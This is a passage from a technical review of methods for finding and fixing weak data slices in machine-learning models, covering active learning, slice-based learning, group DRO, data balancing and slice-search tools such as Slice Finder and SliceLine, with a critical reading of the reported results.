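1. In the first round, it picks examples at random from each assertion's flagged cases. People label them, and the model trains on the results.
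2. It measures how far the number of cases flagged by each assertion has fallen since the previous round.
3. It spends a quarter of the next budget evenly across the assertions and the rest in proportion to these falls. Within each assertion, it favours the most severe cases.
4. If no assertion has fallen by at least 1%, it switches to random sampling or uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples on which the model is least sure.

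Suppose flickers fell by 20% and overlapping vehicles by 5%, and the next budget is 100 labels. BAL splits 25 labels evenly between the two assertions and divides the other 75 in the ratio 20 to 5, so 60 of those go to flickers and 15 to overlaps. It therefore gives more labels to the errors that new labels seem to be fixing, which are not necessarily the most common.

BAL reached a target score for detecting vehicles in video of a street at night with 40% fewer labels than either random or uncertainty sampling. After five rounds, it scored 1.5 points higher than both on a 100-point scale. It also beat both on driving images. On heart recordings, which had only one assertion, choosing from flagged cases beat random sampling and roughly matched uncertainty sampling.

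Some assertions can also suggest a correction, such as filling in a missing car from its position in neighbouring frames. Training on these corrections raised the score on the street video from 34.4 to 49.9 without any human labelling. The starting model had been trained on still photographs, so part of this gain may come simply from training on footage from that camera.

BAL is based on the assumption that a model with fewer flagged cases is more accurate, which is not always true. The flicker assertion would flag nothing if a detector stopped finding cars altogether or missed a cyclist in every frame. Assertions can therefore have high precision and still miss many of the model's errors, so a team still needs labelled test examples from the slices it cares about.

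### Targeted, random and uncertainty-based collection

The simplest test of targeted collection is to compare it with the same amount of random data. For *HiBug2*, the researchers did this on three image tasks, averaging five runs:

| Task | Original | Random data | Data for weak slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.839 |
| Estimating body poses | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
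| Detecting cars and pedestrians | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.683 |

Targeted data improved results more than random data on all three tasks, although random data provided more than half of the improvement on bears. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) also reports better results with targeted data than with random data on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, with the largest gains on the worst group.

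Recent tests on language models have more mixed results. Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, used detailed marking criteria to find out which abilities a model lacked, then generated 1,000 training examples aimed at those abilities. They compared this with 1,000 examples generated from randomly chosen questions, and tested the trained models on six finance and seven legal benchmarks. The average scores were:

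| Model | Finance: random | Finance: targeted | Legal: random | Legal: targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 51.0 |

Targeting helped two models considerably and the other two by 1.4 points or less. The small differences may be due to chance, since the researchers repeated the tests but apparently not the training. The averages also don't show that targeting did worse on some tasks. Qwen3-8B scored about ten points higher with targeted data than with random data on judging the sentiment of financial text, but nine points lower on questions about company filings and 12 points lower on questions that combine tables and text. In seven of the eight averages, targeted data also beat data chosen with *EvalTree* (2025), a method that groups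 whole questions.

Two other studies found modest benefits. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), removing the step that targeted weaknesses lowered a model's average score from 45.2% to 43.2%. *IndustryLLM* (2026) compared 25,000 targeted questions and answers with 25,000 chosen uniformly. The targeted set did slightly better, but the paper gives no estimate of how much of the difference was due to chance. About a fifth of the questions were probably in both sets, which would have made any difference harder to see.

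Uncertainty sampling can fail badly when the model is confidently wrong about a whole slice. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) trained classifiers to find hate speech against religious groups in a set of online comments, where 1.3% of comments contained it. The first hateful examples labelled were all directed at Muslims. Each sampling method then chose more comments to label, with no information that other religions were missing. The classifier trained with uncertainty sampling found only 2% of the test comments attacking other religions, fewer than the one trained with random sampling.

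A method that looked for comments unlike those already labelled raised this to 55%, and its overall F1 score was not significantly different from the best method's. The test set had only 63 such comments, but the researchers repeated each experiment 25 times. On news articles, where the missing topic was easier to recognise, almost every method found it. No method solved the hate-speech task, because more than four in five of the comments each classifier flagged were false alarms. Someone who knows which religions are missing can search for them directly with a slicing function.

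## Changing the model: extra capacity for chosen slices

If a model fails even on its training examples from a slice, collecting more of them is unlikely to help, and the team may have to change the model. The team could train a separate model for each slice, but a product with hundreds of slices would need hundreds of models. Chen and colleagues designed slicing functions for slice-based learning, a method that keeps one model and adds a small number of parameters for each slice.

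### The parts of a slice-aware model

Take a model that decides whether a street image shows a cyclist, with one slice for night images and one for images with a bus. The slice-aware version has six parts:

1. The backbone is an ordinary network without its last layer, such as BERT for text or a ResNet for images. It turns each input into an embedding *z*.
2. An indicator head for each slice reads *z* and gives a score *q*<sub>i</sub> for whether the input belongs to slice *i*. It learns this from the slicing function's answers.
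3. A linear map for each slice turns *z* into a new vector *r*<sub>i</sub>, the slice's expert representation.
4. A single prediction head, which all the slices share, turns each *r*<sub>i</sub> into a score *p*<sub>i</sub> for the original question of whether there is a cyclist.
5. An attention step takes a weighted average of the expert representations to form a vector *z*′.
6. A final head makes the model's prediction from *z*′.

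The model also has a base slice that contains every example. The expert representation for this slice covers the general case, so the other expert representations only have to capture how their slices differ from it.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

indicator loss = Σ CE(*q*<sub>i</sub>, λ<sub>i</sub>)

expert loss = Σ λ<sub>i</sub> × CE(*p*<sub>i</sub>, *y*)

final loss = CE(*h*(*z*′), *y*)

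Here λ<sub>i</sub> is the slicing function's output (1 or 0), *y* is the correct label and *h* is the final head. CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. In the expert loss, λ<sub>i</sub> removes all examples outside the slice, so each expert representation is trained only on its own slice. The three losses have equal weight, and one of the conference's reviewers asked Chen and colleagues why.

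### How the attention step works

The weights in the attention step are

*a* = Softmax(*Q* + |*P*|)

where *Q* contains the membership scores and *P* the prediction scores for all slices, including the base slice. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and scores further from 0 in either direction mean more certainty, so |*P*| measures how confident each expert is. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each number and divides the results by their total. For an image of a dark street without a bus, the numbers might be:

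| | Night | Bus | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership score | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| Confidence | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 3.5 | −2.8 | 4.5 |
| *e* to the power of the sum | 33.1 | 0.06 | 90.0 |
| Weight | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

The final head then works from a vector that is about three quarters general and one quarter specific to night images.

An expert with high confidence can get a large weight even when the image probably isn't in its slice. If the bus expert's confidence were 8 instead of 0.2, its weight would be 0.55, although the indicator head gives only a 5% probability that the image belongs to the bus slice. Chen and colleagues see this as a strength, because a confident expert can still contribute when its indicator is unreliable. But the bus expert has trained only on images with buses, so its confidence on other images may be a poor guide to its accuracy.

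The slicing functions are used only in the training losses. The deployed model doesn't need them because its indicator heads estimate slice membership from *z*. This works only if slice membership can be inferred from the input. For example, if a slicing function uses information from a patient's medical record that the X-ray doesn't contain, the indicator head cannot learn to recognise the slice.

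### Tests on artificial data

Chen and colleagues first tried the method on artificial points in a plane. A straight line separated the two classes for more than 95% of the points, and two small slices near the line broke the pattern. They compared five approaches. "Separate heads" means a shared backbone with its own prediction head for each slice and no attention step. A mixture of experts trains a complete model for each slice and another network to combine their answers. Data programming, the group's earlier method, weights the slicing functions without looking at the inputs. The F1 scores were:

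| Method | Overall | Slice 1 | Slice 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.6 | 52.9 | 68.8 |
| Data programming | 96.9 | 44.1 | 43.8 |
| Separate heads | 96.7 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Mixture of experts | 98.5 | 88.2 | 87.5 |
| Slice-based learning | 97.9 | 91.2 | 81.3 |

The mixture of experts did best overall and on slice 2, but slice-based learning came close with about half as many parameters. The paper misstates two comparisons. It gives the average gain over the ordinary network on the two slices as 38.2 points, but that is the gain on slice 1 alone; the average is 25.4. It also says slice-based learning came within 6.25 points of the mixture of experts on average, but 6.25 is the gap on slice 2; the average gap is 1.7.

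The attention rule was also tested on a second artificial dataset, which had four slices. The full rule scored 82.7 overall, compared with 79.3 for confidence alone, 78.1 for membership alone and 77.1 for equal weights. On the fourth slice, however, it scored 66.7, while the three alternatives scored between 72.0 and 78.6.

Chen and colleagues also added noise to a slicing function. At 40% noise, the indicator head still gave low probabilities to the wrongly marked points. At 80%, it gave all points roughly the same probability, which left the function with little influence. They show this only in heatmaps of one simple example, without scores. Scattered mistakes like these are also easier to filter out than consistent ones. If a brightness rule for the night slice always captures tunnels, the indicator head will probably learn that tunnels belong there.

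### Results on text and driving video

The three real tasks were CoLA, in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable; RTE, in which it judges whether one sentence follows from another; and detecting cyclists in driving video. RTE and the cyclist task use F1. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which takes account of right and wrong answers in both classes and is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect model. For the hand-tuned version of separate heads, the researchers tried several loss weights for each weak slice. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs, with the average gain across slices and, in brackets, the largest gain on any slice:

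| Method | CoLA | CoLA slices | RTE | RTE slices | Cyclists | Cyclist slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 57.8 ± 1.3 | – | 67.0 ± 1.6 | – | 39.4 ± 5.4 | – |
| Separate heads | 57.4 ± 2.1 | +1.1 (+12.7) | 67.9 ± 1.8 | +2.9 (+12.7) | 37.4 ± 3.6 | −0.7 (+6.3) |
| Separate heads, hand-tuned | 57.9 ± 1.2 | +0.4 (+6.3) | 69.4 ± 1.8 | +4.2 (+10.7) | 36.9 ± 4.2 | −1.7 (+6.3) |
| Mixture of experts | 57.2 ± 0.9 | +1.3 (+20.0) | 69.2 ± 1.5 | +3.9 (+10.9) | out of memory | out of memory |
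| Slice-based learning | 58.3 ± 0.7 | +2.5 (+19.0) | 69.5 ± 0.8 | +4.6 (+10.9) | 40.9 ± 3.9 | +2.3 (+15.6) |

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report gains of up to "19.0 F1 on slices and 4.6 F1 overall". Neither description matches the paper's results table, which is the same in the conference proceedings. The 19.0 is a gain in Matthews correlation on CoLA, where the mixture of experts gained 20.0. The abstract on the conference website has the more accurate "19.0 points". The 4.6 is the average gain across slices on RTE, where the overall score rose by 2.5 points, from 67.0 to 69.5. Similarly, the paper's "2.3 F1 points overall" for cyclists is a slice average, and the overall gain was 1.5.

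The overall gains on CoLA (0.5 points) and cyclists (1.5) are smaller than the ordinary network's variation between runs. The gain on RTE (2.5) is larger than that variation, but hand-tuned separate heads and the mixture of experts came within 0.3 points of the method's score. RTE's test set had only 275 sentence pairs, so the gain is about seven more correct answers. The average gains on slices are better evidence for the method, since it had the highest slice average on all three tasks.

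The largest gains deserve more caution, because picking out the largest results exaggerates them. Chen and colleagues print 11 slicing functions for CoLA, whose test set had about 1,000 sentences, and some of those slices are probably small. On sentences that end with an adverb, both slice-based learning and the mixture of experts overfitted. In the cyclist task, the largest gains were on images with benches and buses. All the test frames came from a single clip, so these gains may reflect a few places along one street. The validation frames came from the same clip, alternating with the test frames in batches of five, which makes the test easier than detecting cyclists on a new street.

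Slice-based learning increased the number of parameters by 12% on CoLA and 10% on the other two tasks, while a mixture of experts adds a full copy of the model for every slice. The paper's text gives an increase of 7% per slice for BERT, but 11 slices would then add 77%, so the total of 12% seems more plausible.

Chen and colleagues worked with practitioners on a submission to SuperGLUE, a set of harder language tasks. It used the same kind of network as earlier submissions and scored 2.7 points higher in total, but the earlier submissions may have differed from it in more than their use of slices.

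They also reused labeling functions as slicing functions, treating the examples on which each function votes as a slice. Compared with data programming, F1 rose from 41.9 to 42.8 on finding married couples in news articles and from 56.4 to 57.7 on finding chemicals that cause diseases. The gains are small, and the paper gives no standard deviations for them.

### Random slices work too

A slice-aware model has more parameters than an ordinary one and combines several sets of predictions, and either change might improve it even if the slices were meaningless. *Slice-Aware Neural Ranking* (Penha and Hauff, 2020) tested this with models that rank candidate replies to a question. Penha and Hauff chose slicing functions to pick out cases they expected to be hard, such as long questions and right answers that share few words with the question. For comparison, they trained models with ten random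 slices, each containing half of the training data.

Their measure, mean average precision, is 1 when every relevant reply ranks above every irrelevant one. The averages over five runs were:

| Dataset | No slices | Random slices | Written slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE | 0.850 | 0.877 | 0.883 |
| MANtIS | 0.684 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
| MSDialog | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.818 |
| Quora | 0.819 | 0.837 | 0.840 |

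Random slices improved the score on all four datasets, while written slices improved it on three and lowered it on MSDialog. The average gain across the four was 0.015 with random slices and 0.012 with written ones. Penha and Hauff conclude that part of the benefit comes from combining predictions, as in an ensemble of models, or perhaps from the extra parameters (116 million on one dataset instead of 110 million). They also find some value in the written functions, which did significantly better than random ones on the slices of ANTIQUE and Quora.

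Chen and colleagues did not test random slices in their original experiments, so some of their overall gains might have appeared with any choice of slices.

### Rare requests to a voice assistant

In *Handling Long-Tail Queries with Slice-Aware Conversational Systems* (2021), Wang, Kim and colleagues at Amazon tried slice-based learning on the model that chooses which application should handle a request to a commercial voice assistant. They wrote slicing functions for 20 rare intents, such as buying a book. They measured how often the model made the same choice as the existing production system, which is an imperfect measure of how often it was right.

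The ordinary model agreed with the production system on more than 99% of all requests, but agreement was about 1.4 percentage points lower on the rare ones. Slice-based learning raised agreement on the rare requests by about 0.1 points, which the researchers consider significant given the volume of traffic. Upsampling, which repeats rare examples during training, lowered agreement on those requests by 0.06 points.

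The results for individual intents suggest that slice-based learning's main advantage over upsampling was that it did less harm. Upsampling lowered the score on 12 of the 20 intents, by an average of 2.4 points, though a 21-point drop on one very rare intent accounts for most of that. Slice-based learning lowered the score on five, by an average of 0.2 points. Its largest gain was two points, on an intent with more than 10,000 examples, and it made no difference on the five intents with fewer than 1,000 examples. The researchers warn that 200 intents would make the model considerably more complex, since each needs its own indicator head and expert.

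The original attention rule also does not work directly with more than two possible answers, because each expert then has several prediction scores, and *Q* + |*P*| can no longer be computed as written. The Amazon team tried combining the scores into one number and leaving them out. Both versions performed about equally well, so the confidence term, |*P*|, may be unnecessary.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Slice-Aware Representations with Mixture of Attentions*, proposed a different attention step for such tasks and retested the original method on CoLA. The original method raised F1 by 11 points on long sentences and 7 points on questions, but it raised the Matthews correlation, on a scale of 0 to 100, by only 2 points on each. Both overall scores fell by one point. The same change can therefore look large or small depending on the metric, which is another reason to read the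 "19.0 F1" as a result for F1 only. The new attention step raised accuracy by up to seven points on a slice of short requests, but that slice had only 122 examples, so the gain amounts to about nine requests.

### Training for the worst group

A team can also leave the model's design alone and make errors on some examples count for more in training. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

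minimise over models: max<sub>g</sub> (average loss on group *g*)

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples instead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made group DRO practical for large networks. Their algorithm gives every group a weight and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group and an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by *e*<sup>ηℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the model's loss on the example and η is a small step size.
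3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model on the example, with the size of the update multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.1. After the algorithm has visited each group once, the weights are about 0.48 and 0.52. After it has visited each group ten times, with the losses unchanged, they are about 0.31 and 0.69.

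Each group in the tests combined a label with a misleading feature. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the misleading feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences are related. Contradictory pairs often contain words such as "never", so a model can learn to rely on those words.

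With standard settings, group DRO did little for two of the three datasets. A large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones, partly by memorising them. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has no high-loss group to focus on. On the worst group of CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both had an accuracy of 41.1%. A much stronger penalty on large parameters prevented memorisation, and group DRO then reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

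After a wider search for good settings, Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with upweighting, which samples every group equally often:

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average accuracy | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average accuracy | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
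| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Average accuracy | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

These gains on the worst group are far larger than the average slice gains from slice-based learning, but group DRO was tested on different tasks, each with a strong misleading feature that reweighting could counteract. Group DRO also lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, whereas Chen and colleagues aimed to avoid any drop in overall performance.

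Group DRO treats a neglected group the same as one that is impossible to predict. If cyclists in dark clothing are invisible in night photographs, their loss stays high and the algorithm keeps shifting weight to them from the other groups. The method also requires a group label for every training example. Slicing functions can supply these labels, but their slices often overlap, and group DRO is not designed for overlapping groups.

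### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, found a way to reweight training examples without using group labels. They train an ordinary model for a short time and collect the training examples it gets wrong. Then they train a new model on the full data, with each of those examples repeated a fixed number of times. The idea is that a model stopped early has mostly learned a shortcut, so its errors are concentrated in the groups where the shortcut fails.

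On Waterbirds, this was largely true. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the errors, and the first model misclassified 87.5% of them. The particular images hardly mattered, because when Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified image with another from the same group, the final model's accuracy on the worst group fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. A likely weakness is that wrongly labelled examples would also count as errors, so the second model would see them repeatedly.

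Over four datasets, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. However, it needs group labels on a validation set to choose the training time and the number of repetitions. Choosing these by average accuracy instead lowered the worst group's accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The validation set can be small, since 119 labelled images were enough for Waterbirds. Slicing functions could therefore be useful for this method even if a team runs them only on its validation data.

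### When simple balancing is enough

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated these comparisons with 50 combinations of settings for every method, each run five times. They included subsampling, which throws away examples until every group is as small as the smallest, and class balancing, which samples each label equally often and needs no group labels for training. The fourth dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments that may be toxic. The table compares worst-group accuracy in the two studies:

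| Study | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
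| Idrissi and colleagues | Class balancing | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Subsampling groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Ordinary training improved the most, by 13 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA, probably because of the wider search for settings. Just Train Twice's average lead over ordinary training shrank to 0.6 points, and class balancing did better than both. Group DRO had the highest average only because of its large lead on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged about one point higher than Group DRO and trained several times faster.

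Subsampling leaves just 224 training images for Waterbirds, 56 from each of the four groups. It still works, which shows how much the network benefits from earlier training on other photographs. On MultiNLI, subsampling discards about 96% of the data, which may be one reason it did worse there.

Group labels mattered most for choosing among models. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, the worst group's accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. For a team that already has slicing functions, the easiest step is therefore to use slice scores when choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. If that is not enough, the team can try balancing the data before it considers group DRO or extra heads. Where slice-based learning belongs in this order is uncertain, because studies have not compared it with these methods under the same conditions.

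### Fixing slices in large pretrained models

A team may be unable or unwilling to retrain a large pretrained backbone. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes retraining only the last layer, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. The method is based on the idea that ordinary training usually learns the useful features, such as the shape of a bird, and goes wrong mainly in how much weight the last layer gives to the background.

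The evidence for retraining only the last layer is good but incomplete. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trained the backbone on one part of the data and retrained the last layer on another, and reports results that compare well with group DRO and Just Train Twice. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), retraining a whole image network with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 51.6% to 73.8%, and last-layer retraining raised it further. But in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also tested the method on medical data and found that the retrained models could still rely on misleading features. The last layer can only use what the embedding contains, so if the backbone has never learned to tell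 a small collapsed lung from a healthy one, retraining the last layer will not help.

*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) adds small trainable modules, called adapters, to a pretrained model. Their role is similar to that of the expert representations in slice-based learning, but the aim is to improve performance on groups where the model does poorly, without group labels for the training data.

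With language models, a team can also change only the prompt. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) tested prompts from several automatic optimisers and simple edits that made the model more or less strict. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracies on the two classes. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts improved the worst group's score by 1.9 points. But the best of 36 equally good prompts would appear to gain 2.7 points on average by chance, so this result is no evidence of an improvement.

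Tracking only the worst group's score can also hide progress that separate scores for each slice would show. In a test on toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised the score on Amharic, originally the lowest, by 6.1 points. German then had the lowest score, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant.

Four of the optimised prompts significantly improved results for the group that was originally worst on the main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. None of these gains carried over to either of the two other models tested, and two of the prompts made the group's results significantly worse on at least one of those models. A team that replaces its model may therefore have to write a new prompt to improve results on the same slice.

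## Searching tables of features for weak slices

Someone usually has to find a weak slice before they can collect data for it or change the model to do better on it. When the inputs are rows of a table, such as patient or customer records, a program can search for weak slices.

Such programs define a slice by one or more conditions that must all hold, such as "country = DE and degree = PhD". They usually divide numeric features, such as age, into ranges. The number of possible slices grows exponentially with the number of features. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) points out that 100 yes-or-no features give over 1.3 million slices with up to three conditions. Of these, 200 have one condition, 19,800 have two and 1,293,600 have three. With no limit on the number of conditions, there are about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> slices.

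A search program therefore has to avoid checking most slices. It also has to rank slices by more than error rate, because the highest error rates usually occur on slices with only a handful of examples.

### Slice Finder and effect size

Slice Finder, the program by Chung and colleagues, compares the model's average loss on a slice with its average loss on all other examples. Their experiments use log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that always answers 50% has a log loss of 0.69. For a slice *S* and the remaining examples *S*′, the effect size is

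φ = √2 × (loss(*S*) − loss(*S*′)) / √(σ<sub>S</sub>² + σ<sub>S′</sub>²)

where the two σ are the standard deviations of the losses on individual examples. The effect size is thus the difference in average loss divided by a typical standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Chung and colleagues give these figures for a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000:

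| Slice | People | Log loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Professional occupations | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The loss for people with doctorates is 60% above the overall figure, but the effect size is fairly small because losses vary widely from person to person (the formula implies a standard deviation of about 0.65). People in professional occupations have a higher loss than men but a smaller effect size, because men are compared with women, whose loss is only 0.22, while professionals are compared with everyone else, whose loss averages about 0.33.

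Slice Finder also tests whether the difference could be due to chance. It checks both effect size and significance because almost any difference is statistically significant in a large enough dataset. A gap of 0.02 between the 20,000 men and 10,000 women would be significant at the 5% level, although its effect size would be only 0.03.

The user chooses a minimum effect size and the number of slices to find. Slice Finder ranks the slices that pass both checks by fewest conditions, then largest size, then greatest effect size. It therefore ranks simple, large slices above those where the model does worst.

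### Two ways to search

Slice Finder's more thorough method is lattice search. A lattice here is a diagram with the whole dataset at the top, slices with one condition below it, slices with two conditions below those, and so on. The program works down it level by level:

1. Calculate the effect size of every slice with one condition.
2. Put the slices that reach the minimum in order and test each for significance, using alpha-investing to limit false alarms. Report those that pass.
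3. Add one more condition to every slice that failed either check, but skip any combination that lies inside a reported slice.
4. Repeat with the new slices until the program has found enough or has none left.

The alternative is to train a decision tree to separate the examples the model gets wrong from those it gets right. Each branch of the tree is a slice, and the program checks the branches level by level in the same way. This can be quicker, but a tree divides the data into parts that don't overlap. If it splits on marital status first, every later slice includes a condition on marital status, and the program may miss a simple weakness related to education.

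On the census data, the first five slices from the lattice search were married people (14,065 people, effect size 0.58), husbands (12,463), wives (1,406), and two groups of fewer than 100 people, each sharing one exact amount of reported capital gains. The husbands and wives total 13,869, so together they are nearly the same people as the married slice. The tree also found the married people, but two of its other slices contained seven and five people. Slices this small could appear because Chung and colleagues assumed for this comparison that every slice was statistically significant.

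To measure how accurately each method found weak slices, they started with artificial data with two features and a model that made no mistakes on it. They planted weaknesses by picking random slices and flipping each label in them with a probability of 50%, so that the model did no better there than guessing. They then used the F1 score to measure how well the examples in the reported slices matched those in the planted ones. Lattice search did better than the decision tree, and both did much better than k-means clustering, which groups similar examples without looking at the model's errors. The ranking was the same on census data, but the scores were lower, partly because the program also found existing weaknesses, which counted as mistakes.

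Clustering was a weak baseline, since its groups had an average effect size of around zero. The planted slices were also defined by one or two conditions on recorded features, which is exactly the form that lattice search looks for. The test shows that the search works when a weakness has this form, but it doesn't measure how often real weaknesses have it.

### SliceLine's score

Slice Finder does not look inside a slice that it has already reported. If it reports women, with an error rate of 20%, it will never reach women over 60, even if their error rate is 60%. It may not reach combinations at all: on the census data, it went on to slices with two conditions only when the user asked for at least 70 slices. Sagadeeva and Boehm object that such rules can hide the most interesting slices. Their program, SliceLine, instead gives every slice a score:

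score = α × (*e*<sub>S</sub>/*e* − 1) − (1 − α) × (*n*/|*S*| − 1)

Here *e*<sub>S</sub> is the average error on the slice, *e* is the average error overall, *n* is the number of examples and |*S*| is the number in the slice. The first term raises the score of slices with high error, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. SliceLine returns the highest-scoring slices that have a score above zero and meet the minimum support.

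Suppose a slice contains 10% of the data and has three times the average error. The first bracket is 3 − 1 = 2 and the second is 10 − 1 = 9. With a weight of 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 9 = −3.5, so SliceLine would not report the slice. With a weight of 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 9 = 1.45.

In fact, no slice can score above zero with a weight of 0.5. Let *s* be the slice's share of the examples and *f* its share of all errors. Then *e*<sub>S</sub>/*e* equals *f*/*s*, *n*/|*S*| equals 1/*s*, and the score becomes

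0.5 × (*f*/*s* − 1) − 0.5 × (1/*s* − 1) = (*f* − 1) / 2*s*

A slice cannot contain more than all of the errors, so *f* is at most 1 and the score is at most zero. For other weights, the score is positive only if

*f* > *s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − α)/α

The error rate that a slice needs, as a multiple of the average, is therefore:

| Slice's share of the data | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 | Weight 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
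| 50% | impossible | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 10% | impossible | 7 | 1.5 |
| 1% | impossible | 67 | 6.2 |

Sagadeeva and Boehm describe a weight of 0.5 as the balanced setting, at which a slice with twice the error and half the size of another gets the same score. Their formula gives the smaller slice twice the score, so the two scores are equal only if both are zero. Their printed algorithm also defaults to 0.5, but their experiments on pruning and speed used 0.95. A separate Python version from DataDome defaults to 0.6, at which a slice with 10% of the data needs more than 70% of all errors. Anyone who gets an empty list with the default weight should try a higher one before concluding that the model has no weak slices.

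Even a weight of 0.95 excludes some slices that matter. At that weight, the condition above implies that a slice must contain more than 1/19, or about 5.3%, of all errors. If cyclists at night account for 3% of a detector's errors, SliceLine will not report that slice, even if the detector misses every cyclist in it. A team that cares about rare but dangerous cases has to raise the weight or write a slicing function for those cases.

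### Exact search by pruning

SliceLine can find the highest-scoring slices without checking every combination of conditions. Adding a condition to a slice can remove examples but can't add any, so the slice's size and total error can only stay the same or fall. Its average error can rise, because the removed examples may be ones the model gets right.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples and 1,000 errors, the minimum support is 100 and the weight is 0.95. Slice A has 2,000 examples and 150 errors, and slice B has 500 examples and 60 errors. Their overlap can have at most 500 examples and 60 errors. Its score would be highest if all 60 errors fell within 100 examples, an error rate six times the average. Even then, the score would be 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 99 = −0.2. SliceLine can therefore discard "A and B", and every longer combination that includes both, without looking at the data.

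The program discards a combination if it cannot reach the minimum support, if its best possible score is zero or less, or if that score is no better than the lowest on the current list of top slices. As the list improves, the program can discard more. It checks the remaining slices together by matrix multiplication, which counts how many of a slice's conditions each row meets. A row belongs to the slice if it meets all of them.

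Sagadeeva and Boehm tested SliceLine on real datasets that ranged from 397 salary records to 192 million rows of advertising data. On the salary data, with its rows and columns doubled, a search without pruning or removal of duplicates ran out of memory after four levels. On census data with 32,561 rows and 14 features, SliceLine took 5.6 seconds to search combinations of up to three conditions, and no more than 68 seconds with any setting. The advertising data had 75.6 million different feature values, but only 209 occurred often enough to meet the minimum support. Searching combinations of up to six conditions took 42 minutes on a cluster of 12 worker machines.

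Several of the larger datasets had such strongly correlated features that Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions, so the results there are exact only up to that length. Their experiments measured speed, but not whether the slices were useful or would reappear in new data. One dataset of 2.5 million census records had no labels, so they created them by clustering.

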